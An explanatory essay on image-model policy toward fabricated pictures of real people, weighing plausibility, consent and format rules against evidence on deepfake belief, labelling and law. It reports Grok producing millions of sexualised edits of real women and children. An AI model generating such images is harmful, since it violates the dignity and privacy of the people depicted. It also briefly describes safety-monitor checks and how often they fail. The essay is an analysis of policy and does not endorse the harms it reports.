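# Should image models treat plausible and implausible fabrications of real people differently?

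## The question and the terms it turns on

Image models are programs that turn a written description into a picture or change an uploaded photograph. Many can draw a famous person from a name alone, and a user who supplies a photo can get a similar result for almost anyone. A *fabrication* is a picture that shows a real person, recognizable to viewers, in an event that never happened, whether the model drew it from nothing or edited a real photograph. The best-known early cases date from March 2023. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes how pictures of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket, Donald Trump under arrest and Vladimir Putin behind bars went viral that month.

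Companies that run image models have to decide which fabrications of real people their models will produce. One proposal would base that decision partly on how believable the event is, given what people know about the person. Under this rule, a model would be more likely to draw a politician walking on the moon than the same politician taking a bribe. Whether the rule is a good one depends on several properties of an image that people often confuse with one another.

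### Four requests about one senator

Take an invented politician, Senator Vale. A user asks an image service for one of these:

- **A:** a photorealistic image of Vale riding a dragon over the capitol
- **B:** a photorealistic image of Vale taking an envelope of cash in a car park
- **C:** scene B as a cartoon
- **D:** a photorealistic nude of Vale

A and B differ in *plausibility*, which is how likely a viewer finds the depicted event, given what that viewer knows about the person. The quality of the picture doesn't affect plausibility. The envelope scene is just as plausible when rendered clumsily as when rendered flawlessly, and a better rendering doesn't make the dragon more likely. An event can be implausible without being impossible. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a university news article, describes an experiment with real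 clips and deepfakes (videos that AI has fabricated or altered). The clip that participants classified most accurately, at 89% correct, was a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation before the election.

B and C show the same event but differ in *photorealism*, which is how closely an image resembles a photograph, whatever it shows. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) uses the word this way in its coding scheme, where a photorealistic image imitates the exactness of a photograph or film but may show impossible or highly unlikely circumstances. Scene A is photorealistic in this sense. Kamali and colleagues showed 450 generated images and 149 real ones to 50,444 people, and they count a generated image as more photorealistic the more often people fail to tell it from a real one. This measure avoids relying on anyone's opinion of what looks real, but it also depends on plausibility.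 Viewers would reject A at a glance because of the dragon, so A would score as barely photorealistic however good the rendering. Comparing a rule about events with a rule about photographic style requires the stylistic sense, because the two rules partly overlap under the other one.

Researchers can vary plausibility while keeping nearly everything else the same. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) did this with three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. All three used the same footage, background and tone of voice. The plausible one showed her calling for the parties to come closer together, as the real Pelosi had done. The other two showed her attacking the Democrats or praising the Republicans. The researchers asked viewers an open question about the video, without hinting that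 it might be fake, and sorted the answers. Of those who saw the plausible version, 69.6% accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5% of those who saw an implausible one.

Plausibility and photorealism are separate properties of an image, but viewers do not judge them separately. Among people who gave reasons for doubt, 41.8% of those who saw an implausible version said that the video looked artificial or manipulated, compared with 15.6% of those who saw the plausible version, even though the footage was the same. The unlikely message seems to have made people look for flaws, or notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

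*Context* is everything that reaches the viewer along with the picture: a caption, a label, the account that posted it. Scene B is the same image under the heading "AI-generated" as it is when posted by an anonymous account, but its context is different. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed mock posts to 877 German Instagram users and asked whether the event shown had really taken place. One fake showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. On a scale from 0 (definitely did not happen) to 1 (definitely did), the same image had an average rating of 0.389 without a label and 0.255 with the label "AI-generated".

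Harm is also a separate matter, as request D shows. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) distinguishes images that harm whoever sees them from images whose harm depends on background knowledge. Its example of the second kind is the fake arrest of Trump, which means little to someone who knows nothing about Trump or the court case, whereas a nude needs no such knowledge. The paper also separates harm that begins when an image is made from harm that begins when it is shared. A misleading picture of a politician may do no harm while it stays on the user's computer, whereas a sexual image can violate the person's privacy as soon as it exists. So D can wrong Vale even if no viewer believes it and the user never posts it. Scene B does harm mostly by being believed, but PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research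 in which fakes hurt candidates even when viewers realised they were fake.

### Who believes what

The most important number for a scene like B is its *belief rate*, the share of viewers who take the image for a record of a real event. Plausibility, photorealism and context all affect it. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) paired AI images with false headlines and found that people believed a headline more when they had rated its image as more realistic.

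Few studies measure the belief rate exactly. Kamali and colleagues asked whether an image was real or AI-generated, which is a question about the picture. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event took place, and a viewer convinced that Vale is corrupt could answer yes while knowing that the picture is a cartoon. They also report average ratings, so a score of 0.389 could mean that about four people in ten were sure the event happened and the rest were sure it did not, or that nearly everyone mildly doubted it. The shares that Hameleers and colleagues report come closer, although about a fifth of the answers in each group did not address authenticity and often just expressed dislike of Pelosi.

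Genuine pictures can also score well below 1. In the German experiment, an authentic photograph of Trump in a safety vest averaged 0.529. People doubt odd things that did happen, so a low score for a fabrication is more informative when there is a real picture to compare it with.

Plausibility also depends on the viewer. Vale's supporters, who think the senator is honest, may find the envelope scene absurd, while Vale's opponents may find it just what they expected. Anyone writing a policy on "plausible events" therefore has to specify which viewers must find them plausible.

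It is not clear how large that gap is in practice. Hameleers and colleagues found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in how readily they spotted the Pelosi fakes. According to WashU, party affected judgements of authentic videos more than judgements of deepfakes. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, an experiment in which 1,800 people judged political images, similarly found that participants often dismissed genuine photographs that conflicted with their partisan views. The clearest partisan effect in this work is therefore that people reject authentic material they find unwelcome. Still, the Pelosi result may not apply to Vale and the envelope. Both parties knew roughly what Pelosi stood for, so both could notice a speech that did not fit. How plausible a bribe seems depends on opinions of Vale's character, which already differ between supporters and opponents.

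A stranger who has never heard of Vale can judge a fabrication only by general knowledge, such as that dragons do not exist and that politicians sometimes take bribes. In the Pelosi experiment, 47.1% of those who doubted an implausible version cited the gap between the speech and Pelosi's known positions, which a stranger could not notice. There is a hint that general knowledge can be a weak check on belief. Guo and colleagues tested headlines about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena, and found that how surprising people found an image did not predict whether they believed the headline. This is weak evidence, because surprise is only a rough measure of implausibility and nobody in that experiment had to judge a familiar politician.

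Almost everyone would therefore find scene A implausible, while the plausibility of B depends on the viewer. Many of the fabrications a service has to worry about resemble B.

### How an image service decides

A service usually checks a request at more than one point. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, sets out a typical sequence of checks. Suppose a user asks for scene B.

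1. A language model reads the request and compares it with the written policy. It can refuse at this stage, before the image model receives anything.
2. A *safety monitor*, a separate model that checks requests and images against the policy, examines the text and any picture that the user has uploaded. It also has to consider them together, since a photo of Vale in a car park is innocent and so, in most settings, are the words "add an envelope of cash".
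3. The image model generates the picture.
4. The monitor examines the result, and can block it before the user sees it.

The last check exists because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful picture. In an example from Bariach and colleagues, the prompt "person" happens to produce a defamatory image of somebody recognisable. None of these checks is fully reliable. In a test reported in NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), OpenAI's new generator illustrated false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

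A plausibility test could run at the first check, on the written description of the event, or at the last, on the picture itself. Either way, the software would need some information about Vale. OpenAI describes the new danger as one of realism. It says the model's pictures look more like photographs than its predecessor's did, and that without safeguards this could make deepfakes more convincing.

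The service can respond to a request in four ways: make the image as asked, refuse, alter the request, or make the image and label it. Altering the request, for instance by offering cartoon C to a user who wanted photograph B, is known as *safe transformation*. Some labels are visible captions, and others are machine-readable marks. OpenAI attaches two machine-readable marks: C2PA metadata, which records the file's origin in an industry-standard format, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind.

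Labels help only if they stay with the image and people read them. *Context loss* is the spread of an image without the caption, label or account that showed it was invented, and it happens easily. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

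A case much like scene B was circulating at the start of December 2026. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, describes fake photographs of Trump kissing a woman on a golf course, which spread on Threads, X and Instagram as pictures of the president with an assistant. The images had lost their context but still carried an invisible watermark that tied them to OpenAI's tools. People scrolling past could not see the watermark, and ZeroGPT, one of the first detectors to appear in a web search, rated the picture "93% real".

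The service decides once whether to generate a picture, based on the user's request, but the belief rate depends on people who see the picture later, somewhere else, perhaps with a new caption. A user who wants scene B for a novel's cover and a user who wants it for a smear can type the same words.

### Three positions

A *plausibility rule* restricts plausible fabrications more than implausible ones. A *consent rule* restricts fabrications made without the depicted person's permission, whether or not they are plausible. A *format rule* restricts fabrications based on their photorealism, labelling or use, regardless of how likely the event is.

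In their pure forms they sort the four requests quite differently. "Restrict" here covers altering, labelling and refusing.

| | A: dragon | B: envelope | C: cartoon of B | D: nude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rule | make | restrict | restrict | depends on what viewers think of Vale |
| Consent rule | only if Vale agrees | only if Vale agrees | only if Vale agrees | only if Vale agrees |
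| Format rule | restrict | restrict | make | restrict, perhaps only by a label |

Some of these results are awkward. A pure plausibility rule treats the cartoon like the photograph because both show the same event, even if the cartoon is obvious satire. A pure consent rule lets Vale veto the dragon image. The results in column D are worse. A plausibility rule alone would permit a nude of any senator whom nobody could imagine posing for one, and a format rule alone might permit it with a caption.

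A service can combine rules. It could refuse D unless Vale consents, put a visible label on every photorealistic fabrication, and use plausibility only to decide among the remaining requests. The user who asked for the dragon would then get a labelled picture, and the user who asked for the envelope would get the cartoon.

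## The case for allowing implausible scenes and restricting plausible ones

The argument for a plausibility rule starts from the view that faking a picture of someone is wrong because it makes people believe something false. A viewer who takes the envelope scene for a real photograph will think Senator Vale is corrupt, while one who laughs at the dragon forms no false belief about Vale. On this view, a service should restrict an image according to how likely people are to believe it, so it should allow the dragon scene.

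Plausibility is also a rough guide to the user's intent. Someone who wants to smear Vale will ask for a scene that voters might believe, not one with a dragon, so an absurd request suggests that the user isn't trying to fool anybody. A plausible request doesn't prove bad intent, because plenty of honest users want believable scenes too.

### How many people an image deceives

A simple formula makes the argument more exact. The expected deception from an image is

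**N × s × b × d**

where N is the number of people who see it, s is the share of them who see it without its context, b is the belief rate within that share, and d is the average damage per deceived viewer. Multiplying the first three gives the number of people the image deceives. The figures below are invented.

| | N | s | b | People deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: envelope | 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12,000 |
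| A: dragon | 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 300 |
| A, spread fifty times as widely | 5,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 15,000 |

When both pictures reach the same number of viewers, the envelope deceives forty times as many people as the dragon, which supports the rule. The last row shows the rule's limit. If the dragon reaches more than forty times as many viewers as the envelope, it deceives more people. This could well happen, since a funny picture may spread much further than a sordid one.

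A defender of the rule can answer by pointing to d. Someone who believes that Vale rode a dragon probably thinks no less of Vale. If each of those 15,000 people does Vale a hundredth of the damage that a believer in the bribe does, together they do only as much damage as 150 believers in the bribe.

This answer fails for scenes that are both absurd and vile. If the user asks for an image of Vale presiding over a satanic sacrifice, most viewers would dismiss it, but some would believe it and think Vale a murderer. A blog post, *How dangerous are deepfakes?*, quotes the writer Daniel Immerwahr on the "distressing numbers" of people who profess to believe that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control politics. A sensible plausibility rule therefore has to weigh how likely people are to believe a scene against how much damage it would do if they did, and restrict some scenes that almost nobody would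 believe.

The formula also explains why a service might base its generation policy on plausibility. It has to decide before it can know N or s, but the description of the scene gives some indication of b and d.

The formula looks better than it is because it makes the simplifying assumption that everyone who sees the image in context is safe. The "AI-generated" label on the fake Mike Tyson picture reduced belief in the event but did not eliminate it.

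### What circulated in the 2024 US election

*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that most fakes in a sample from the 2024 US presidential election were not believable smears. If most had been, a rule that allowed absurd fabrications would have spared few of them. The paper sorted each fake by whether it was realistic and whether it flattered its subject, and named the four combinations.

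| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Darkfake: 11.6% | Glowfake: 10.1% |
| Unrealistic | Foefake: 34.8% | Fanfake: 43.5% |

An invented affair or crime is a darkfake, and so is scene B. A glowfake might show a candidate giving a rousing speech that never took place. A foefake casts an opponent as Darth Vader, and a fanfake turns a favourite into a superhero or an angel. The examples show that "realistic" mostly refers to the event rather than the style of the picture, so the division is close to the one between plausible and implausible scenes.

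Of the fakes, 78.3% were unrealistic. Wack and colleagues give the sample size as 70, but the percentages fit 69 classified cases: 54 unrealistic (30 fanfakes and 24 foefakes) and 15 realistic (8 darkfakes and 7 glowfakes). A service that refused to make any of them would have blocked 54 unrealistic images to stop eight darkfakes, or nearly seven for each one. A plausibility rule would have restricted only the 15 realistic images. Wack and colleagues similarly warn that a blanket approach would treat satire like a malicious attack by a foreign actor.

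These shares are a poor guide to what people ask image models to make. The cases come from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* as a collection of politically salient fakes, including "cheapfakes", which people make with simpler tools. An image can enter such a collection only if it circulates and someone recognises it as fake, so requests that services refused are missing. If services in 2024 turned down bribery scenes more often than superhero scenes, the sample would overrepresent unrealistic scenes even if users had asked for both equally often.

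The most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing from a catalogue of fakes. Malicious fakes could also be overrepresented, because reporters are more likely to cover a malicious fake of a candidate than a superhero picture. The percentages count items rather than views, so one widely seen darkfake could deceive more people than all the others combined.

The sample is also small and getting old. Even if the 69 cases were a random draw, eight darkfakes would be compatible with a true share of about 6% to 21%. According to Schonauer (2026), in *In Focus*, the laboratory that runs the database has catalogued more than 1,000 English-language posts with fake images or videos since the start of 2025.

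Recorded Future, a security firm, collected its sample differently and got a different result. Its report, *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024), covers 82 deepfakes of public figures from the preceding year and lists scams, false statements and electioneering as the common uses. The firm sells protection against threats, so it will tend to find them. But the contrast is still a reason not to apply the 78.3% figure to political fakes in general, let alone to requests. The election sample does establish that people make absurd pictures of politicians in some quantity, and that a ban on every likeness would prohibit those pictures too.

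### Speech that a blanket ban loses

Some services have imposed something close to that ban. In *Refine your content policies, please*, a post on Adobe's user forum, wallander (2024) reported that Firefly, Adobe's image generator, had refused to draw an emoji with Donald Trump's hair. The user thought the AI could surely tell "a silly request like this" from "a nefarious deepfake". Another forum member, who said they did not work for Adobe, replied that the company wants businesses to use Firefly without fear of legal liability and that avoiding real people's likenesses is safer, which would mean the refusal did not depend on whether the image was a parody or a deepfake.

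The complaint is fair, but it supports the plausibility rule less than it seems to. An emoji with a famous haircut shows no event, so it isn't a fabrication, and a format rule would also allow it. The dragon is a better test, because only a plausibility rule allows it as requested without Vale's permission. Much political satire similarly puts a recognisable politician in a ridiculous scene, and the law often protects it.

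But the plausibility rule would also block some valuable speech. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, describes a film that uses deepfakes of Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill to recreate the Yalta conference. The small talk is invented, and the film is good partly because viewers find it plausible. Sorell also imagines a deepfake that warns people about someone who really is a serial harasser or blackmailer by showing a typical episode. Sorell thinks this can be legitimate, so long as whoever circulates it presents it as a depiction of the kind of thing the person does and not as a recording. A pure plausibility rule would restrict images like these the most, because they are true to character.

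### Whether deepfakes are especially believable

So far the argument has assumed that people do believe plausible fakes. Several philosophers think that the danger is exaggerated.

Sorell argues that technical quality is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. People usually do discreditable things in private, so genuine recordings of those things tend to be of poor quality. The secret recording that helped expose the film producer Harvey Weinstein is more convincing because its poor sound is typical of a hidden microphone. By the same reasoning, a grainy picture of Vale in the car park might persuade more people than a crisp one.

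Sorell cites an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick to show that quality is not enough to make a deepfake convincing. In the experiment, 2,005 people saw versions of a high-quality deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Trump. Only 14.9% of those who saw the shortest clip said afterwards that Obama had ever used the insult, compared with 16.9% of those who saw a full version that revealed the trick.

This half of Sorell's case supports the plausibility rule. If a polished fake can fail to deceive people and a crude one can succeed, a policy aimed at deception has to consider more than how polished the picture is, and the event it shows is an obvious factor. The source matters too. Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, argues that a video's force as evidence depends on where it comes from and what the viewer already believes. People who trust the source, or want the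 story to be true, may overlook even obvious signs of tampering.

The other half of Sorell's case makes restriction look less urgent. Someone trying to swing an election with a fake of a candidate taking cash has to know which voters are undecided and what concerns them, choose the right moment, and get the picture to those voters instead of people already opposed to the candidate. Few amateurs can do all that, and if hundreds try, so many fakes make each one less credible. In terms of the formula, Sorell expects both N and b to be small among the people whose votes might change. Experiments by Barari, Lucas and Munger in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* lend this some support, since they found deepfakes about as credible as false text or audio.

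But fakes can do harm beyond influencing votes. Sorell accepts that a user with a grudge can easily reach the few dozen people who know the victim, and an image service receives requests about private individuals as well as senators. Even if deepfakes are no more convincing than false text, they can still do harm, because people believe plenty of false text.

Habgood-Coote (2023) offers a different reason for calm in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, arguing that people who learn something from a photograph rely on a whole social practice of making and checking pictures, as well as on their eyes. Habgood-Coote borrows an example from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Immerwahr calls this habit "social verification".

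Social verification works much better for public events than for secret ones. If Vale had resigned, or flown over the capitol on a dragon, every newspaper would have reported it, so their silence is strong evidence that the picture is fake. A bribe in a car park is supposed to be secret. The newspapers would be silent at least for a while even if it had happened, so their silence is weak evidence that the picture is fake. The check is weakest for hidden misconduct, which a plausibility rule would restrict most.

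Habgood-Coote's examples from the history of photography mostly fit this argument. Trick postcards of a hunter shooting elephant-sized rabbits in Iowa probably convinced no one. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert combined street views, posed actors and the heads of real people into scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had just fallen. The prints carried dates and names and sold widely. Nobody knows how many buyers believed they were genuine, but Habgood-Coote thinks the public probably took them seriously.

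William Mumler's photographs of ghosts complicate this argument, because a significant part of the public seems to have believed them too. Presumably many of the believers already thought that spirits visited the living, which would have made a ghost in a portrait plausible to them. A service that judged plausibility by its own idea of what is possible would have allowed Mumler's pictures as harmless fantasy.

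One of Habgood-Coote's reassurances no longer holds. In 2023 a convincing deepfake video still took skill, large sets of images and a lot of computing power, but anyone can now get a convincing still picture by typing a sentence. Expertise offers limited protection against such fakes. *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice* (Satta, 2026) is only one person's account, but its author is a philosopher who works on social epistemology, the study of how people get knowledge from one another.

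On the other side of the debate, Don Fallis and Regina Rini argue that fakes do damage even when they fool nobody. Rini worries that recordings, which keep people honest because they can expose a lie, lose this power once a liar can call any recording a deepfake. Fallis worries that each fake makes genuine recordings worse evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 100 pictures of politicians taking cash are circulating and 90 are genuine. Someone who sees one has good reason to believe it. After users add 200 fakes, only 90 of the 300, or 30%, are genuine, and a careful viewer should doubt them all.

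Sorell replies that fakes don't have this effect if they appear in an openly labelled reconstruction, however many there are, or if the viewer never comes across them. That seems right, but Fallis's point still applies to plausible fakes that circulate as real. His point is also a second argument for the plausibility rule, and it doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. Fake images of bribery make real photographs of it less useful as evidence, a harm that fake images of dragons don't do because there are no real photographs of dragons.

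Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, agrees with the sceptics that deepfakes have not visibly changed an election, but attributes this to voters hearing so much spin and so many lies that they take little political material at face value. If politics became more honest, people would trust more of what they saw, and fakes would work better. How often people believe fakes would then depend partly on a country's politics, which no image service controls. The evidence about elections is thin, however. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign used fake pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a health official whom many Republicans disliked. DeSantis still lost the nomination, but a candidate can lose for many reasons, so his loss doesn't show that the pictures had no effect.

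Cavedon-Taylor also argues that a fake of a candidate having sex with an animal could lose the candidate votes even if every viewer knew it was fake, because the association would stick and make the candidate ridiculous. Wack and colleagues suspect that flattering but unrealistic fakes can work in a similar way. During the 2024 campaign, Trump supporters shared pictures featuring P'Nut, a pet squirrel that had become a cause after officials put it down, and viewers could warm to Trump without believing that the squirrel had endorsed him. In both cases b is close to zero, so the formula puts the expected deception close to zero, and a rule built on it would allow the animal picture despite the harm it could do.

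## The case for one rule based on consent

Defenders of a consent rule argue mainly from the injury to the person shown. In their view, scene D, the nude of Senator Vale, is wrong because of what the user does to Vale, whatever the audience believes.

Suppose the user prints "AI-generated" across the nude in large letters and sends it to everyone in Vale's office. No one believes the image is real, so the expected deception is zero, but Vale still has to sit in meetings with people who have seen it. A politician falsely shown taking a bribe can at least try to correct the record, but Vale can't because there is no claim to deny.

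Bariach and colleagues sort the harms of generated likenesses into seven types and note that one nude can be both sexual harassment and defamation. Defamation requires viewers to think less of Vale, and it will usually be worse if they believe the picture is real, but the picture can be harassment even if nobody believes it.

The same paper holds that most harms arise only when somebody distributes the picture, which makes it harder to justify applying the consent rule when the image is made. One could even say that a nude kept on the user's computer is closer to a private fantasy than to a violation of Vale's privacy. A service doesn't have to settle this, because it can't tell which users will keep the picture to themselves, and Vale can't make colleagues forget it once they have seen it.

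### Why the Oversight Board rejected labels

The clearest official statement of this view is *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The ruling covered two posts. The Instagram post showed a woman resembling an Indian public figure, nude from behind with her face visible. The Facebook post showed someone groping a nude woman who resembled an American public figure. Neither user hid that the image was AI-generated. The Instagram user described the account as sharing only AI images of Indian women, and the Facebook user posted in a group for AI creations.

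The Board decided that both pictures should be removed. It rejected labels because the harm came from people sharing and viewing the images and "not solely from misleading people about their authenticity". The Board also recommended that Meta treat signs of AI generation as evidence that the person had not consented. Moderators have to find some indication that the subject of a leaked photograph objects, such as a vengeful caption, but they could treat the fabrication of a nude as that indication. So an AI label, which makes the envelope picture safer, would be a reason to remove the nude.

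The user who posted the American picture said the aim was to entertain people, not to harass anyone. But Michael McNamara, who helped to steer the EU's ban through parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release that nudification apps exist to humiliate, degrade and objectify people. In Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, the researcher Pfefferkorn describes the public posting of AI nudes as an attempt to drive women out of positions of power. The Board cites research that people also post them to build an audience or make money. A consent rule lets a service avoid this dispute over motive, because anyone who posts such an image without permission breaks the rule, whatever their purpose.

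The evidence on the harm these images do is less precise than the ruling's conclusion. The Board cites studies in which victims described shame, helplessness and paranoia, but those studies cover real intimate pictures as well as fakes, and they don't isolate the harm of images that everyone recognises as fake.

The Indian case also shows why a platform's rules on sharing may take effect too late. A user reported the picture, but nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it automatically. It closed an appeal the same way. Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case. Meta told the Board that it had added the American image to its bank of known violations because of media reports, and that there had been none about the Indian image, as will be true for most victims.

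### What Grok made in public

A much larger case began in the last days of 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit real photographs of women and children to undress them, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to separate estimates by the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

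Users sent these requests to the chatbot's account on X, so people who saw the exchange knew they were looking at an edit. The images still caused an international scandal, though this would have been one of the less harmful ways to fake a nude if deception were the whole problem. Some copies must have circulated without the exchange and fooled people, but they probably weren't the main cause of the outcry.

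Musk at first defended users' freedom to generate whatever the law allowed, according to Social Media Today. Under threat of bans in several regions, xAI then changed the software and limited image generation to paying customers. In June 2026 *WIRED* examined hundreds of public links to material from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. The journalists found dozens of pages with explicit content, including deepfakes of famous women and at least one political figure, according to Antipov's (2026) summary in *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine*. Some pictures were obviously synthetic and others were photorealistic. After the journalists contacted the companies, some pages stopped opening and X removed posts.

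These numbers don't give a failure rate. Grok's creations aren't public by default, so the links show only part of what users made, and nobody outside the company knows how many requests the filters stopped. Researchers told the journalists that undressing real people had become harder since January. But rival services refused some prompts that Grok accepted, so better protection was possible.

xAI allows some sexual content, and this makes its task harder. A picture of an invented adult can be acceptable when the same picture of a real woman is not, so the filter has to work out whether the person exists. A consent rule frees software from judging how believable an event is, but the software still has to recognise people.

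Politicians are frequent targets. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. The study uses "associated" broadly, and the researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. They also found 22 members whose portraits, biographies or social media accounts appeared on pages that linked directly to a nudification tool. Visitors to these pages can use the tool to make the images themselves, and a rule about sharing has no effect until they have made them.

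### What the European ban covers

The EU responded by regulating the tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the EU's AI Act, prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The ban also covers video and audio, and a separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

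The ban applies whether or not anyone believes the event happened. It covers "realistic" depictions, which a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, defines as showing the person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner", however unrealistic the context. The ban therefore covers a lifelike nude of Vale on a dragon but not a cartoon nude of Vale. The closest the text comes to a plausibility test is the recital's exclusion of "physically impossible" depictions of a body, which concerns anatomy rather than events. In the terms used here, the EU has combined a consent rule with a format rule.

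The ban doesn't require perfect filters. Placing a system on the market breaks the law in two cases:

- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design makes the material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A person or company that uses a system breaks the law only if they use it to make such material. A provider whose product is meant for intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the people shown. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

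The narrow wording excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity, so it would not cover many of the bikini edits that people asked Grok for. Yet the human rights group Witness, in its submission to the Oversight Board, described a deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini as potentially very harmful in its cultural setting.

The ban has a second gap, for pictures that are already intimate. Changing one counts as manipulation only if the change exposes more of the body or alters the sexual activity, and the recital gives a new background as an example of a permitted change. Suppose someone has a real nude that Vale once sent to a partner, and uses AI to move the scene from a bedroom to the senate chamber. The result would be a fabrication made without consent, and it would be damaging if people believed it. This ban seems not to cover it,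 though other laws might. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so the boundaries may become clearer.

### Rights over a likeness

A broader consent rule would also cover clothed people, and the law has moved some way in that direction. Bariach and colleagues trace the idea to 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings of a famous actress on her deathbed. The complaint can't have depended on photographic realism, since the images were drawings.

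Such disputes led to two kinds of right. One protects privacy and personal integrity, and the other, the American right of publicity, protects the commercial value of a famous face. About half the US states recognise the right of publicity. Some countries, including the United Kingdom, have no general right of either kind and rely on other laws.

Newer proposals address AI. In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending copyright law to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person without that person's consent. The NO FAKES Act, a US bill reintroduced in April 2025, would give people control over "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance. Both proposals make exceptions for satire and parody, and the American bill also exempts news, documentaries and commentary. Both deal mainly with publication. As reintroduced, the American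 bill would cover a generator chiefly when its main purpose was to produce unauthorised replicas of particular people, and a general image service could deny that this was its main purpose.

All these rights depend on deciding whom a picture shows, and courts have found that hard. In an American case that Bariach and colleagues discuss, a man sued the rapper Cardi B because an album cover put his back tattoos on a model whose face was not visible. The court left a jury to decide whether viewers could identify him. An image service has to make such decisions without a jury. It can easily recognise Vale's name in a prompt, but a user can also describe a senator's hair, glasses and home state without naming them.

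### Consent as a product feature

OpenAI built a consent rule into Sora, a video app launched in September 2025. Users could record their face and voice as a "cameo" and decide who could put them in videos. They could later withdraw permission and remove videos they appeared in. For private people, this is close to what defenders of the consent rule want, because the service holds proof of permission.

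The consent rule did not protect audiences, and no consent rule can. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, let everyone use his cameo, and a popular clip in the style of security-camera footage showed him stealing graphics cards from a shop. The rule allowed the clip because Altman had agreed to appear. A viewer who saw it elsewhere, without knowing it was a joke, could have taken it for evidence of a theft.

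Politicians have stronger reasons to consent to misleading pictures. Vale would gladly approve a photorealistic image of Vale carrying a child out of floodwater. The image would deceive voters, who would not have been asked for their consent.

Another problem was that Sora let users depict dead historical figures, who could not record a cameo. In October 2025, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. Cameo, a company that sells video greetings from celebrities, also sued over the trademark, and OpenAI renamed the feature "characters". In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

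### A veto for the powerful

The main objection to a general consent rule is that it lets powerful people forbid mockery of themselves. A warning from the United Arab Emirates suggests where this can lead. Ata (2026), in *UAE warns against AI-generated images of national symbols, public figures without approval*, reports that the country's National Media Authority told people in September 2026 not to generate images or videos of public figures without prior official approval. The authority cited rules that require respect for the system of government and its institutions. The same rules separately prohibit false or misleading material, so the approval requirement does more than protect people from deception.

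A defender of consent can fairly reply that this is a different rule, because the state gives permission rather than the person shown. But the difference is small when the people shown run the state.

The objection also applies in countries with a free press. Vale would consent to the picture of Vale as an angel and refuse the one of Vale as Darth Vader. Wack and colleagues' election sample contained many images of both kinds. A service that followed a strict consent rule would block the attacks and produce the flattery, so the rule would bias political imagery as well as reduce it. An opt-out, such as the one OpenAI has offered public figures, gives the same veto to anyone who uses it.

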